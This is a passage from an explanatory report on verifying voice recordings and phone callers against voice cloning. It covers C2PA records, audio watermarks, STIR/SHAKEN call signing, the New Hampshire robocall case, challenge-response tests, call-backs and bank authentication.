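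Another weakness is that the hash skips parts of a file. The researchers changed the location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checker displayed the false location without a warning. Records can also expire with their certificates. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. A reliable time stamp should prevent this, because it lets a checker test whether the certificate was valid on the date of signing.

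These examples are all images, but audio files use the same kinds of certificates and time stamps, so most of the weaknesses should affect them too. Version 2.3 of the standard includes some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, includes none of the rest. The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, are more hopeful about files signed in a highly secure environment, but not about files from conventional offline recorders.

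### Marks that show where someone edited

A failed hash check shows that a file has changed, but not where. A fragile watermark can help locate the change because it breaks wherever someone alters the recording, whereas ordinary watermarks are designed to survive damage.

In *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs*, Özer, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a mark that also preserves what the speaker originally said. They compress the speech with a neural codec and hide the compressed copy in the recording itself, by replacing the last bit of each sound sample. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives 16,000 hidden bits per second. The codec SNAC needs 980 bits for a second of speech, plus 64 to mark where each copy begins, so the number of copies that fit is

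16,000 / (980 + 64) ≈ 15

Replacing a word destroys the bits hidden in that stretch of audio, but copies elsewhere in the recording survive. The decoder recovers each bit by majority vote across the copies, uses the bits to rebuild the original speech, and compares the result with the recording it received. A large mismatch indicates an edit.

The researchers tried this on 1,480 recordings, replacing, deleting or inserting words. They recovered the hidden copy without bit errors every time. The rebuilt speech scored only 1.63 to 1.75 on a quality scale from 1 to 4.64, but they describe it as fully intelligible.

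Finding the edits was harder. With the best codec, the equal error rate was about 8% for words pasted from the speaker's other recordings, 10% for cloned words and 17% for deletions. The rebuilt speech never matches the original exactly, so a short edit can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences. A simpler mark that contains a hash of each short segment revealed nearly every edit, but it can't be used to recover the missing words. A recorder could in principle embed both marks, as some earlier systems did.

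These tests involved no noise or compression. Saving the file as an MP3 would probably destroy the hidden bits everywhere, so the reader couldn't tell an edit from ordinary compression. *SpeechVerifier* (2025) describes an attempt at a mark that tolerates harmless processing but still reveals tampering. Özer and colleagues' method uses no secret key, so a forger with the software could edit a recording and mark it again, unless the recorder had signed the original data.

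### Privacy and unsigned recordings

A record that helps to authenticate a recording can also expose the person who made it. The record may include the time, place and device, and software can collect and compare these details automatically. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, by the campaign group World Privacy Forum, examines C2PA as a new source of data and its links to identity systems. If a phone signed every file with the same certificate, anyone could connect an anonymous recording of a corrupt official to its maker's holiday videos. Google says it designed the Pixel 10's certificate handling to protect privacy.

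C2PA lets people leave out or remove some of this information. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that receives footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it. The group can then vouch for the footage with its own signature, but only to people who trust the group.

Young and colleagues warn that people may discredit genuine recordings for lacking a record, which could harm those who choose not to sign. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without a record, and says it doesn't want to create two classes of media. Yet its 2026 guidance tells organisations to treat files with missing records cautiously.

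How much a missing record should count depends on how many genuine recordings have one. If clones never carry a trusted record, and a share f of genuine recordings still carry theirs when they reach the listener, the likelihood ratio for a missing record is

1 / (1 − f)

| Genuine recordings that still carry a record | How many times more probable a missing record is for a clone |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
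| 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 20 |

Very few voice recordings probably carry a signed record at present, so a missing record is almost no reason for suspicion. If signing became nearly universal, a missing record would be a strong reason for suspicion. Genuine recordings would then come under suspicion if they were made by people with old phones, people whose messaging app had removed the record, or witnesses who had turned signing off for their own safety.

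## Can a phone call be authenticated while it happens?

Phone companies can authenticate the number a call displays, but no widely used system authenticates the person speaking. In the United States, only a little over half of calls arrive with a signature for the number, and many fraudulent calls carry the highest grade of signature. Asking the caller to do something odd with their voice exposes many clones made with older software, but some genuine callers also fail this test. Hanging up and calling the person on a known number works better than either method, because it doesn't rely on anything the caller sends.

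### How phone companies sign a number

The calling side of a phone call supplies the number to display, and for decades the network passed it on unchecked. A business can use this honestly to show its main number on every outgoing call, but a fraudster can also use it to show the number of the victim's daughter or bank, which engineers call spoofing.

STIR/SHAKEN is meant to make spoofing harder. Suppose a woman calls her mother. The daughter's phone company creates a short token that contains both phone numbers, the time and a grade called the attestation level. The company signs the token with a private key and sends it with the call. The mother's phone company then checks the signature against the signer's certificate, and the check fails if somebody changed the number on the way. A thief can't copy the token onto another call either, because the called number or the time would be wrong.

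The attestation level states how much the signing company knows about its customer. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) sets out the definitions. (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, regulates American phone companies.)

| Level | Does the company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? | Typical call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A subscriber calling from her own mobile phone |
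| B | Yes | No | An office using numbers that another company issued |
| C | No | No | A call arriving from abroad |

The receiving company uses the level, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

Even a correct A attestation covers only the phone number. A thief who calls from his own phone or a stolen one can get an A, and the signature stays valid even if he speaks through voice conversion software. Calls made inside WhatsApp don't enter the phone network, so STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover them.

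### How many calls arrive signed

The token can travel only over internet-based phone networks, so a call loses it if any company along the route uses older switching equipment. American phone companies had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. Five years later, 54.8% of calls reached the receiving company with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and counts the calls that its customers receive, so the national figure may differ.

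That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded. It followed a fall from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus figures quoted in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). Small companies account for much of the unsigned traffic. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* summarises a report by TNS, which sells call screening. In 2025, 85% of calls between the largest carriers had a signature, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

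Some of the signature loss may be deliberate. Trade groups told the FCC that scammers route calls through old equipment to remove the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed requiring companies that still use old equipment to adopt another way of authenticating calls on it. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to ban companies from routing calls through old equipment when they could use a route that keeps the signature, and to make them block most internet calls that arrive unsigned.

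France's phone companies began cutting off unsigned calls in October 2024, starting with those that show landline numbers. Ofcom, the British regulator, decided in February 2024 not to require signing for the time being. It relies instead on phone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely show a British number.

### How far to trust an A

A signature's reliability depends on the company that signs the call. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is wrong, but a B may be accurate because a company that gives a B doesn't vouch for the customer's link to the number. TNS has clearer evidence of careless signing. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller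 carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

An A attestation still helps phone companies filter robocalls, but it is much too weak to show that a caller is who they claim to be. In TransNexus' August figures, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C, so a call with an A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall.

Criminals can also get an A-level signature from a careful carrier by using a SIM box, which holds many ordinary SIM cards and turns internet calls into mobile calls. The carrier sees one of its own subscribers calling from the right number, so it signs the call as A-level. TNS lists SIM boxes as one of the reasons to trust A-level calls less.

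In November 2026 the FCC adopted rules that will require internet phone companies to get new security certifications before they can obtain US numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the vote also shut out several Chinese telecom firms. The rules should make it harder to obtain numbers for mass calling, but a spoofer can still display someone else's number.

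### The New Hampshire robocall

The best documented test of call signing against a cloned voice took place on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. Voters received 9,581 calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message called Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters "a bunch of malarkey" and told people to save their vote for November. (Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November.)

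Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. According to an FCC commissioner's statement, he needed an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording. CyberScoop reports that the calls displayed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Sullivan was not involved in the calls.

Lingo Telecom, a Michigan phone company, put 3,978 of the calls onto the network and gave each one an A. Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, had no connection with Sullivan's number. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the A inadvertently. It later said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. It produced a one-page form from 2021 in which Life promised to identify its customers and to have a verified link to the numbers they used. The FCC found this inadequate because Lingo had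 checked nothing itself.

The FCC argued that the A-level attestation made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. An accurate B-level attestation might not have stopped the calls either, because many legitimate calls have one. Voters would still have had no information about the voice.

Tracing the calls went much better. In a traceback, investigators start with the company that delivered a call and work backwards, asking each company where it got the call. A signature can shorten the search by identifying the company that signed the call. Within ten days, the phone industry's traceback group had identified Lingo to the FCC. Lingo named Life, which named Voice Broadcasting, a business under the same ownership. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer, who admitted responsibility.

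The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. Under the settlement, it may give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself issued to the caller, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). That is stricter than the industry standard, which also accepts other evidence that a customer may use a number.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the spoofed calls. New Hampshire charged him with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, as Telecompetitor reports. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, but he had not denied organising the calls, so the verdict gives no reason to doubt that they were traced correctly.

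### Asking the caller to whisper

A challenge-response test checks the voice itself. The person who answers might ask the caller to whisper a random sentence, so the caller can't record it in advance.

In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such tasks. They made 18,600 genuine recordings of 100 people reading sentences, first normally and then while doing tasks such as whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth, speaking in a high pitch and playing music. They then used FreeVC, a voice conversion program, to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, which produced 1.6 million clones.

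Their software gave each recording a score:

score = [(1 − task done) + words lost + (1 − quality / 5)] / 3

"Task done" is 1 if the software recognises the task, such as a whisper, and 0 if it doesn't. "Words lost" measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the sentence is missing or wrong in an automatic transcript. "Quality" is an estimate of how listeners would rate the sound out of 5. In one part of the study, a score above 0.25 counted as fake. The table applies the formula to four invented callers who have to whisper a sentence.

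| Caller | Task done | Words lost | Quality | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who whispers | 1 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.10 | Accept |
| A clone that turns the whisper into ordinary speech | 0 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.43 | Reject |
| A customer who speaks softly instead | 0 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.38 | Reject |
| A thief who switches the software off and whispers himself | 1 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.10 | Accept |

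Failing the task adds 0.33 to the score, which is enough for a rejection, and genuine callers sometimes fail. Human checkers who listened to a sample of the genuine recordings found that about 8% of those for the ten best tasks didn't follow the instruction. The figure was 57% for speaking while holding the nose, which was not among the ten.

To compare the tasks, Mittal and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen clone would score worse than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing would give 50%, while the figure was 56% for ordinary speech and averaged 88.7% for the ten best tasks. Speaking over instrumental music reached 98%, and cupping the mouth and using foreign words each reached 97%. Clapping (51%) and coughing or whistling (54%) were almost useless.

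The researchers then picked clones that sounded good and resembled their targets, and mixed them with an equal number of genuine recordings. The table shows how often people and software classified the clips correctly on the ten best tasks.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who had seen the software's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, overruled when the software was more confident | 84.5% |
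| Software alone | 87.7% |

Mittal and colleagues favour the third arrangement because it leaves 56% of decisions to people, but the software did better by itself. When a listener was right and the software was wrong, the software's verdict led the listener to switch to the wrong answer 30% of the time.

If the software misjudged real people as often as clones, about one genuine caller in eight would fail the test. A call centre could tolerate that error rate only for calls that were already suspicious, and it would need another way to check the people who failed. The test takes about six seconds, and most participants said they were willing to do the tasks, but Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that the system would need adjusting for people with speech impediments.

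The results probably overstate how well these tasks would work now, because FreeVC was one of the weaker programs in the Zhejiang University study and Mittal and colleagues didn't test commercial cloning services. Tasks also go out of date quickly. An earlier system, D-CAPTCHA, had used nine of the same tasks against an older cloning program, and six of them were ineffective against FreeVC. In a follow-up, D-CAPTCHA++, other researchers showed that imperceptible changes to the sound could be used to attack the original system, and they retrained it to resist such changes.

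Mittal and colleagues argue that some task will always defeat cloning software, because the software doesn't simulate the physics of the human body. This seems doubtful, since software can already produce ordinary speech without simulating vocal folds, and it could learn to whisper from recordings of whispers. In 2025 ElevenLabs released a text-to-speech model that whispers when given a written instruction, although the company did not at first recommend it for live conversation.

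The thief in the last row of the table could pass more easily by switching off the voice conversion for one sentence and performing the task himself. PITCH has no recording of the real customer to compare with, so it can't detect the change of speaker. A listener might notice the change in an ordinary voice, but whispering or cupping the mouth disguises it. Comparing the response with an enrolled voiceprint might catch the switch, but speaker verification is less reliable on whispered speech. For the music task, a thief could convert his voice first and add the music afterwards.

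### Warnings from the phone itself

Some phones now warn their owners during a suspicious call. Google began offering Scam Detection on Pixel phones in the United States in late 2024. A language model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a demand for payment in gift cards, and triggers an alert if it finds one. A better voice clone doesn't help the fraudster, because the alert depends on what the caller says.

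However, Google says the feature never runs during calls with the phone owner's contacts. If a fraudster spoofs a daughter's number, her mother's phone will presumably treat the call as coming from a contact and leave the feature off, even though a cloned voice is most persuasive in this kind of call. Google also launched the feature without publishing how many scams it catches or how often it interrupts a legitimate call.

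A second Android warning appears when someone opens a participating bank's app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number. Google said in 2025 that a British trial had helped thousands of people end such calls, but it gave no count of false alarms. LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, instead checks the sound of the call, using a synthetic-voice detector in its calling app.

### Why calling back works

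A call-back works because a fraudster can display any number but doesn't normally control where a call to that number goes. The number displayed on an incoming call comes from the caller's side, but when someone dials that number, the network uses it to find the line or SIM card it belongs to. In New Hampshire, a voter who rang the displayed number would have been calling Sullivan's phone, not Kramer's.

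The quality of the clone therefore no longer matters. To defeat a call-back, a criminal has to interfere with a phone company, an account or one of the two phones, and has to do so in advance for the particular person the victim will decide to call. Mittal and colleagues, who designed PITCH mainly for call centres, say that simple precautions such as calling back can often stop impersonations of relatives.

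### How a call-back can fail

The simplest way for a callback to fail is for the person to call a number that the fraudster supplied. If Paolo Molesini of Fideuram had called a number printed on the forged payment instructions, the criminals could have answered and confirmed them. Returning a missed call has a similar weakness, unless the number matches one the person already had.

On older British landlines, a call could stay connected for a while after the person who received it hung up, as long as the caller stayed on the line. Fraudsters told people to hang up and ring their bank, then played a recorded dialling tone and pretended to be the bank answering. Phone companies have since cut the delay to a few seconds, and using a different phone avoids the problem.

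In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move somebody's number to a SIM card that the criminal holds. Calls to the number then reach the criminal, and calls from it can get a correct A attestation. In a 2020 study, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University tried this on prepaid accounts they had opened with five American carriers. They succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the three largest, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. In 2023, the FCC adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number. A swap also cuts off the owner's phone, so the owner may notice, which limits how long the criminal can use the number.

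Call forwarding can do the same damage without a new SIM card. On many networks, dialling a short code followed by a phone number diverts all incoming calls to that number. Fraudsters pose as phone company staff and talk people into dialling such a code. India's telecommunications department ordered phone companies to suspend forwarding by these codes from April 2024 because of this fraud.

The phone that makes the call-back may also be compromised. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky described Fakecalls, a malicious program that imitated South Korean banking apps. When a victim tried to call the bank, the program could cut off the call, display the bank's real number and connect the victim to the criminals instead. Calling from somebody else's phone would avoid this.

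A thief can also take over a friend's account in a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and calls to the friend through that app then go to the thief. An ordinary call to the friend's mobile number should still reach the friend, unless the thief has taken over the number too.

Sometimes the real person doesn't answer a call-back. A fraudster posing as someone's daughter can prepare for this by saying that her phone is broken or that the police have taken it, which also explains the strange number. An unanswered call-back then seems to support the story, although the real daughter could also miss the call because she is at work. The people around Jennifer DeStefano got past this problem by calling her husband.

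## What should a bank rely on?

A bank should identify customers by a cryptographic key held on their own device, and treat a matching voice as weak evidence at most. Keys offer little protection when criminals clone an executive's voice to order employees to make a payment. The best protection in that case is a call-back by someone the criminals haven't contacted. If a cloned voice has persuaded a genuine customer to send money, that customer will pass every identity check, so the bank can only slow the payment, question it and bear some of the loss.

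### Which banks still accept a voice?

Many large banks and brokerages still let customers identify themselves by voice. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* explains that the bank makes a voiceprint during an ordinary call and later uses it so the customer can skip security questions. The brokerage Schwab has customers say "At Schwab, my voice is my password." US senator Sherrod Brown questioned both firms and four others about cloned voices in May 2023, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. Both still offered voice login three years later. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* also lists Fidelity and the retirement firms TIAA, Transamerica and Empower as users of voice tools in 2026.

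In May 2024, Bank of Ireland announced plans to add voice checks, as Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reports. More than a year earlier, a journalist had used a cloned voice to get into his Lloyds account.

Banks differ in how much access a voice gives. At Bank of Scotland, a caller enters the usual details, says a fixed phrase and reaches an automated service that can transfer money and pay bills. According to Santander's *Telephone Banking*, customers must also call from a number the bank has on file. ANZ, an Australian bank, uses voice inside its app to approve payments of more than A$1,000, so a thief would need access to the app as well as a cloned voice.

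Halifax limits voice login to customers who meet criteria it keeps secret. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088* (2026), an ombudsman accepted that the bank didn't have to tell a man why it had refused to enrol him. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Halifax turns people away because their voices are easy to clone or because its software recognises them badly.

The clearest retreat from voice authentication has been among suppliers. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for its call-centre voice check (Biometric Update, 2025), and Google took its product off its website in July 2025. In *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Mitchell (2025) interviews the consultant Matt Smallman, who gives mostly commercial reasons. Both products were cheap but lacked features that large banks needed, such as detection of synthetic speech. As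 clones improved, the risk of an embarrassing breach made it easier to leave the market.

Smallman also expected Microsoft to let Nuance's Gatekeeper fade away. But Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced a preview of voice checks in the company's newer call-centre software from 31 August 2026, with optional one-time passwords.

### Why banks keep it

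Banks defend voice login mainly by comparing it with security questions. Santander and Halifax both told Vahl it was safer than checks based on what a customer knows. They have a point, because criminals trade old addresses and mothers' maiden names after data breaches, and can often get the other answers by calling customers and posing as the bank. But both methods are weak, and banks can use others.

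Voice checks seemed to work against ordinary impostors. HSBC UK (2021) said its system had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, and that the rate of attempts had halved. Those results predate cheap, convincing voice clones, so they are poor evidence of how well the system would work now.

Some public assurances are out of date or misleading. Santander tells customers its system will recognise an impersonator, but the system accepted Vahl's clone in 2024. Fidelity says nobody can duplicate a customer's voiceprint. That may be true of the stored file, but a thief only needs speech that produces a similar voiceprint.

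An ombudsman made a related mistake in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733* (2026). The ombudsman found it fair for first direct, a British bank owned by HSBC, to rely on a voice partly because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The customer had complained about how the system handled his regional accent, not about cloning, so the ombudsman may have had no reason to look at the tests.

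In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Altman isn't a neutral judge, because he also co-founded a company that sells another way of proving that someone is human. His claim isn't literally true, since the Chinese bank's app rejected more than half of individual clones, but it is fair when a bank relies on voice alone and a thief can try several times.

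The industry replies that a voice should be one signal among several. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that people had long known voice login was "spoofable", and recommended combining it with a PIN, detection software and records of how a customer types or swipes. Neither he nor Altman defends relying on a voice alone, so the remaining question is whether a voice match adds enough to the other checks to be worth keeping.

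In spring 2025, American Banker asked 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments about deepfakes of every kind, including faked faces and videos. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% said they were preparing for them, and 20% said they had no formal plan.

### What standards and regulators say

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) gives the plainest rule: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST allows fingerprints and faces, but only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. It also requires a non-biometric alternative for people who want one.

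NIST gives several reasons for limiting the use of all biometrics. A measured false acceptance rate doesn't account for someone who imitates the customer. A biometric comparison gives only the probability of a match, whereas a password or key is either right or wrong. Other people can also copy a face or a voice without the owner's consent, so neither is a secret. The guidelines cover US government systems, so a private bank may ignore them.

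Banking regulators have been less direct. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance advising the firms it supervises to use forms of authentication that deepfakes can't fake, such as digital certificates and physical security keys, but it did not ban voice login.

European payment rules require devices and software that read a biometric to have a "very low probability of an unauthorised party being authenticated as the payer". The blog longform.social argues that voice checks now fail this test, even when a bank combines them with other checks. But the European Banking Authority listed voice recognition as an acceptable factor in 2019, and the rule sets no numerical limit for "very low". A pass rate of 45% per clone is hard to call "very low", but a bank could point to a much lower rate for human impostors.

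In July 2026 the European Central Bank told eurozone banks to prepare plans for AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank’s October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*. Yubico, which sells security keys, adds its own recommendation that banks start with the way they verify employees and callers.

### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose 45% of clones pass a bank's voice match and 5% evade its detector. If the two results are independent, the share that passes both is

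0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225, or about 2%

Independence is unlikely, though. Good cloning software probably produces speech that both matches the customer and lacks the faults a detector looks for. Suppose one clone in ten is excellent, with a 90% chance of matching the voice and a 32% chance of evading the detector. For the rest, the chances are 40% and 2%. The averages are still 45% and 5%, but the share that passes both is now

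0.1 × 0.90 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.036, or 3.6%

On average, no more than 5% of clones can get past the bank's checks, because the detector catches the rest. The risk is higher than this average, though, because a thief can choose the cloning software that evades the detector most often.

| Assumption | Clones that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| The two results are independent | 2.25% |
| One clone in ten is excellent | 3.6% |
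| Every clone that evades the detector also matches the voice | 5% |
| The thief uses only excellent clones | 29% |
| Independent results, but the detector misses 42.4% of clones | 19% |

The last row uses the miss rate that Neural Defend reported for clones replayed through a loudspeaker. A bank that multiplied the rates from two separate laboratory tests could therefore underestimate its risk about tenfold. It should instead run the same clones through the whole system, over a real phone line, and count how many the system accepts. It should also report the result for the best cloning tool separately from the average.

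A layer of authentication also has to be compulsory to add security. *Authentication with voice recognition* reports that a matching voice replaces security questions at Chase and PostFinance. If someone who fails the voice match can answer questions instead, a thief gets two chances. If a thief can answer the questions for 20% of customers, independently of how well the clone works, the thief will still get into 20% of the accounts where the clone fails.

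| Rule | Calculation | Thieves who get in |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and questions | 0.45 × 0.20 | 9% |
| Voice alone | 0.45 | 45% |
| Voice or questions | 1 − (0.55 × 0.80) | 56% |

Banks need a fallback because some genuine customers fail voice checks. When first direct's system rejected the man with the regional accent on a poor line, an employee tried asking him questions instead. But if the fallback is easier to pass than the voice match, the whole system is weaker than the match alone.

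The best additional layers are checks for warning signs outside the audio, such as an unfamiliar phone, a recent change of address or a first payment to a new recipient. These signs are equally suspicious however good the voice clone is.

### A key on the customer's device

If a bank relies on a key held on the customer's phone, the quality of a voice clone doesn't matter. When the customer sets up the bank's app, the phone creates a private key that it keeps and a public key that it sends to the bank. Each time the bank needs proof of identity, it sends the phone a new random number. The customer enters a PIN or touches the fingerprint sensor, the phone signs the number with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

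An old signature is useless because the random number changes every time. NIST requires the number to have at least 64 bits and the key to have at least 112 bits of strength, or about 5 × 10³³ possibilities. For the highest level of security, the private key must also never leave protected hardware. Keys that a customer can copy between devices through a cloud account are more convenient, but a thief who takes over that account may get the keys.

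A one-time code is weaker because the customer can read it out to a fraudster posing as the bank, who can then type it into the bank's real website before it expires. NIST therefore doesn't count such codes as resistant to phishing. A website login that uses a key can be resistant, because the phone chooses the key according to the site's authenticated address. A fake site has a different address, so it can't obtain a signature that the real bank would accept.

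Phone calls lack that protection because a call has no web address to check. One criminal could ring the bank posing as the customer while another rings the customer posing as the bank and asks them to tap "approve". The message on the customer's phone should therefore state exactly what they are approving, such as "You are calling us to add a new payee". Starting the call from inside the bank's app would help more, since the customer would already have used the key and would know they were talking to the bank.

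ANZ has introduced CallSafe, which lets customers and employees verify each other during calls without sharing passwords. ANZ says it used CallSafe to authenticate customers more than 20,000 times in roughly the first six months. That shows people will use such a feature, but not how much fraud it prevents.

Customers may accept extra steps more readily than banks fear. When Chase let customers add a PIN to the face or fingerprint check in its app, 75% of new biometric users and more than half of existing ones did so, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*.

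### When the phone is lost

Account recovery is the weak point of a device-held key. People lose and replace phones, so a bank needs a way to accept a new key from someone who no longer has the old one. A thief who can't forge a signature can call and claim to have lost the phone. If the bank then relies on a voice match, the key protects it no better against this thief than a voice check alone.

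Even voice login has this problem. HSBC tells customers in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man that if they don't know their telephone security number, they can set up Voice ID by answering extra questions. If they can't answer them, they have to bring photo identification to a branch. Someone who had bought the right personal details could perhaps enrol his own voice as the customer's without needing a clone.

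Texting a code to the customer's number isn't a strong check, because a thief who has carried out a SIM swap will receive the code. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must assess the added risk, offer an alternative and plan to replace them.

A better solution is for the customer to register a second phone or a small security key when signing up and keep it at home, so that the bank doesn't have to judge whether a voice is genuine when one device is lost. For customers without a spare, a bank could require a branch visit, or accept a new phone at once but block large payments to new recipients for a few days. It should also warn the customer through the old phone and all other contact details on file. The delay would be a nuisance for someone stranded abroad, but it would give the real owner time to object.

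Warnings of this kind are not yet standard. According to an August 2026 letter published by the US Senate Finance Committee, Citi and Wells Fargo did not notify customers when thieves were moving their investments to an account at another brokerage, so the customers missed a three-day window in which they could have stopped the transfer. Fidelity and Vanguard let customers block such transfers themselves.

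Not everyone can use an app. *Bank security changes hitting owners of older phones* (RNZ, 2025) reports that BNZ, a New Zealand bank, withdrew the printed cards that some customers used to confirm their identity, and that one customer worried her husband's 2017 phone was too old for the replacement app. In a separate case, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme found a similar change fair because customers could still bank by phone or at a branch (*Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers*, 2025). Phone banking keeps the service accessible, but a thief can use it too. A security key or card reader would protect customers who can't use an app better than a return to security questions.

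### Orders from a cloned executive

Fraudsters who clone an executive's voice usually use it to deceive an employee rather than to pass a voice check. The employee then sends the money with a valid login, so the bank has to verify the payment order as well as the person who enters it.

Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment. If each would approve one fraudulent order in ten, and they judge independently, both will approve one in 100. But if the second person is reassured by the first one's approval and goes along with it half the time, both will approve one in 20. At Fideuram, the same criminals had prepared both men for the request, so the second approval added little protection.

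A second approver should therefore do a separate check as well as sign. One person could check the invoice or contract while the other rings the supposed source of the order, using a number from the company's own directory. The rule should have no exception for secrecy or seniority, because fraudsters who pose as a chief executive nearly always claim both. A bank that receives an unusual order from a company should likewise ring the company on a number it has held for some time, because a recently changed number may belong to the criminals.

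A call-back costs little compared with a large payment. A bank comes out ahead if

chance of fraud × payment × share of frauds that a call-back stops > cost of the call

Suppose a call costs £10 of an employee's time and stops 80% of frauds, and that the bank or its client loses the whole payment when a fraud succeeds.

| Payment | A call-back is worthwhile if fraud is at least this likely |
|---|---|
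| £500 | 1 in 40 |
| £20,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| £5 million | 1 in 400,000 |

Ringing back would be worthwhile for every payment of several million, however the caller sounds, but the bank needs some reason for suspicion before ringing back about a £500 payment.

Holding a payment gives people time to make these checks, but it helps only if they use that time. A hold could also delay a warning from the receiving bank, which can't notice an odd payment until it arrives. A company should therefore require a specific task during the hold, such as a call-back by an employee who had no part in arranging the payment.

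The evidence for these measures comes mainly from how the frauds work and from individual cases, not from trials comparing companies that use the measures with companies that don't. The FBI has given similar advice. In 2026, it added a section on AI fraud to its annual internet crime report and urged businesses to strengthen verification, according to U.S. Bank.

### When the customer really is the customer

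A mother who believes her daughter is in custody will use her own phone, key and voice to send the bail money. Calling her back doesn't help either, because she will confirm the payment. Fraudsters often tell victims what to say if the bank asks, so asking what the payment is for may only produce a rehearsed answer. It is more useful to ask whether she has reached her daughter on the daughter's own number, and to wait while she tries.

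Sometimes the fraudster poses as the bank itself. *Is it really your bank calling?* reports that the British consumer organisation Which? tested the main phone numbers of 14 account providers and could fake at least one number from each of six: HSBC, Lloyds, Santander, TSB, Nationwide and Virgin Money. Phone companies share a list of numbers that never make outgoing calls and block calls that appear to come from them, but the banks had left these numbers off the list. Banks can fix this cheaply by adding them. A bank can also show in its app whether one of its employees is on the line, as Monzo does in Britain.

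**Delays.** Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. Most families could find a daughter they believe is missing in that time, but the delay could also make a house purchase fall through, so a bank can't hold every large payment to a new recipient. For suspicious cash withdrawals, British branch employees can call the police under an agreement called the Banking Protocol.

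British banks run payee checks, which compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. Banks in the euro area have had to do the same since 9 October 2025. This catches a fraudster who falsely claims that the account belongs to a known person or company. It works less well in a fake emergency, because the caller supplies both the account number and the name. If he tells the customer that her daughter's lawyer is called Mark Evans, and an accomplice of that name owns the account, the bank will report a match.

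Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick them into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. A bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud.

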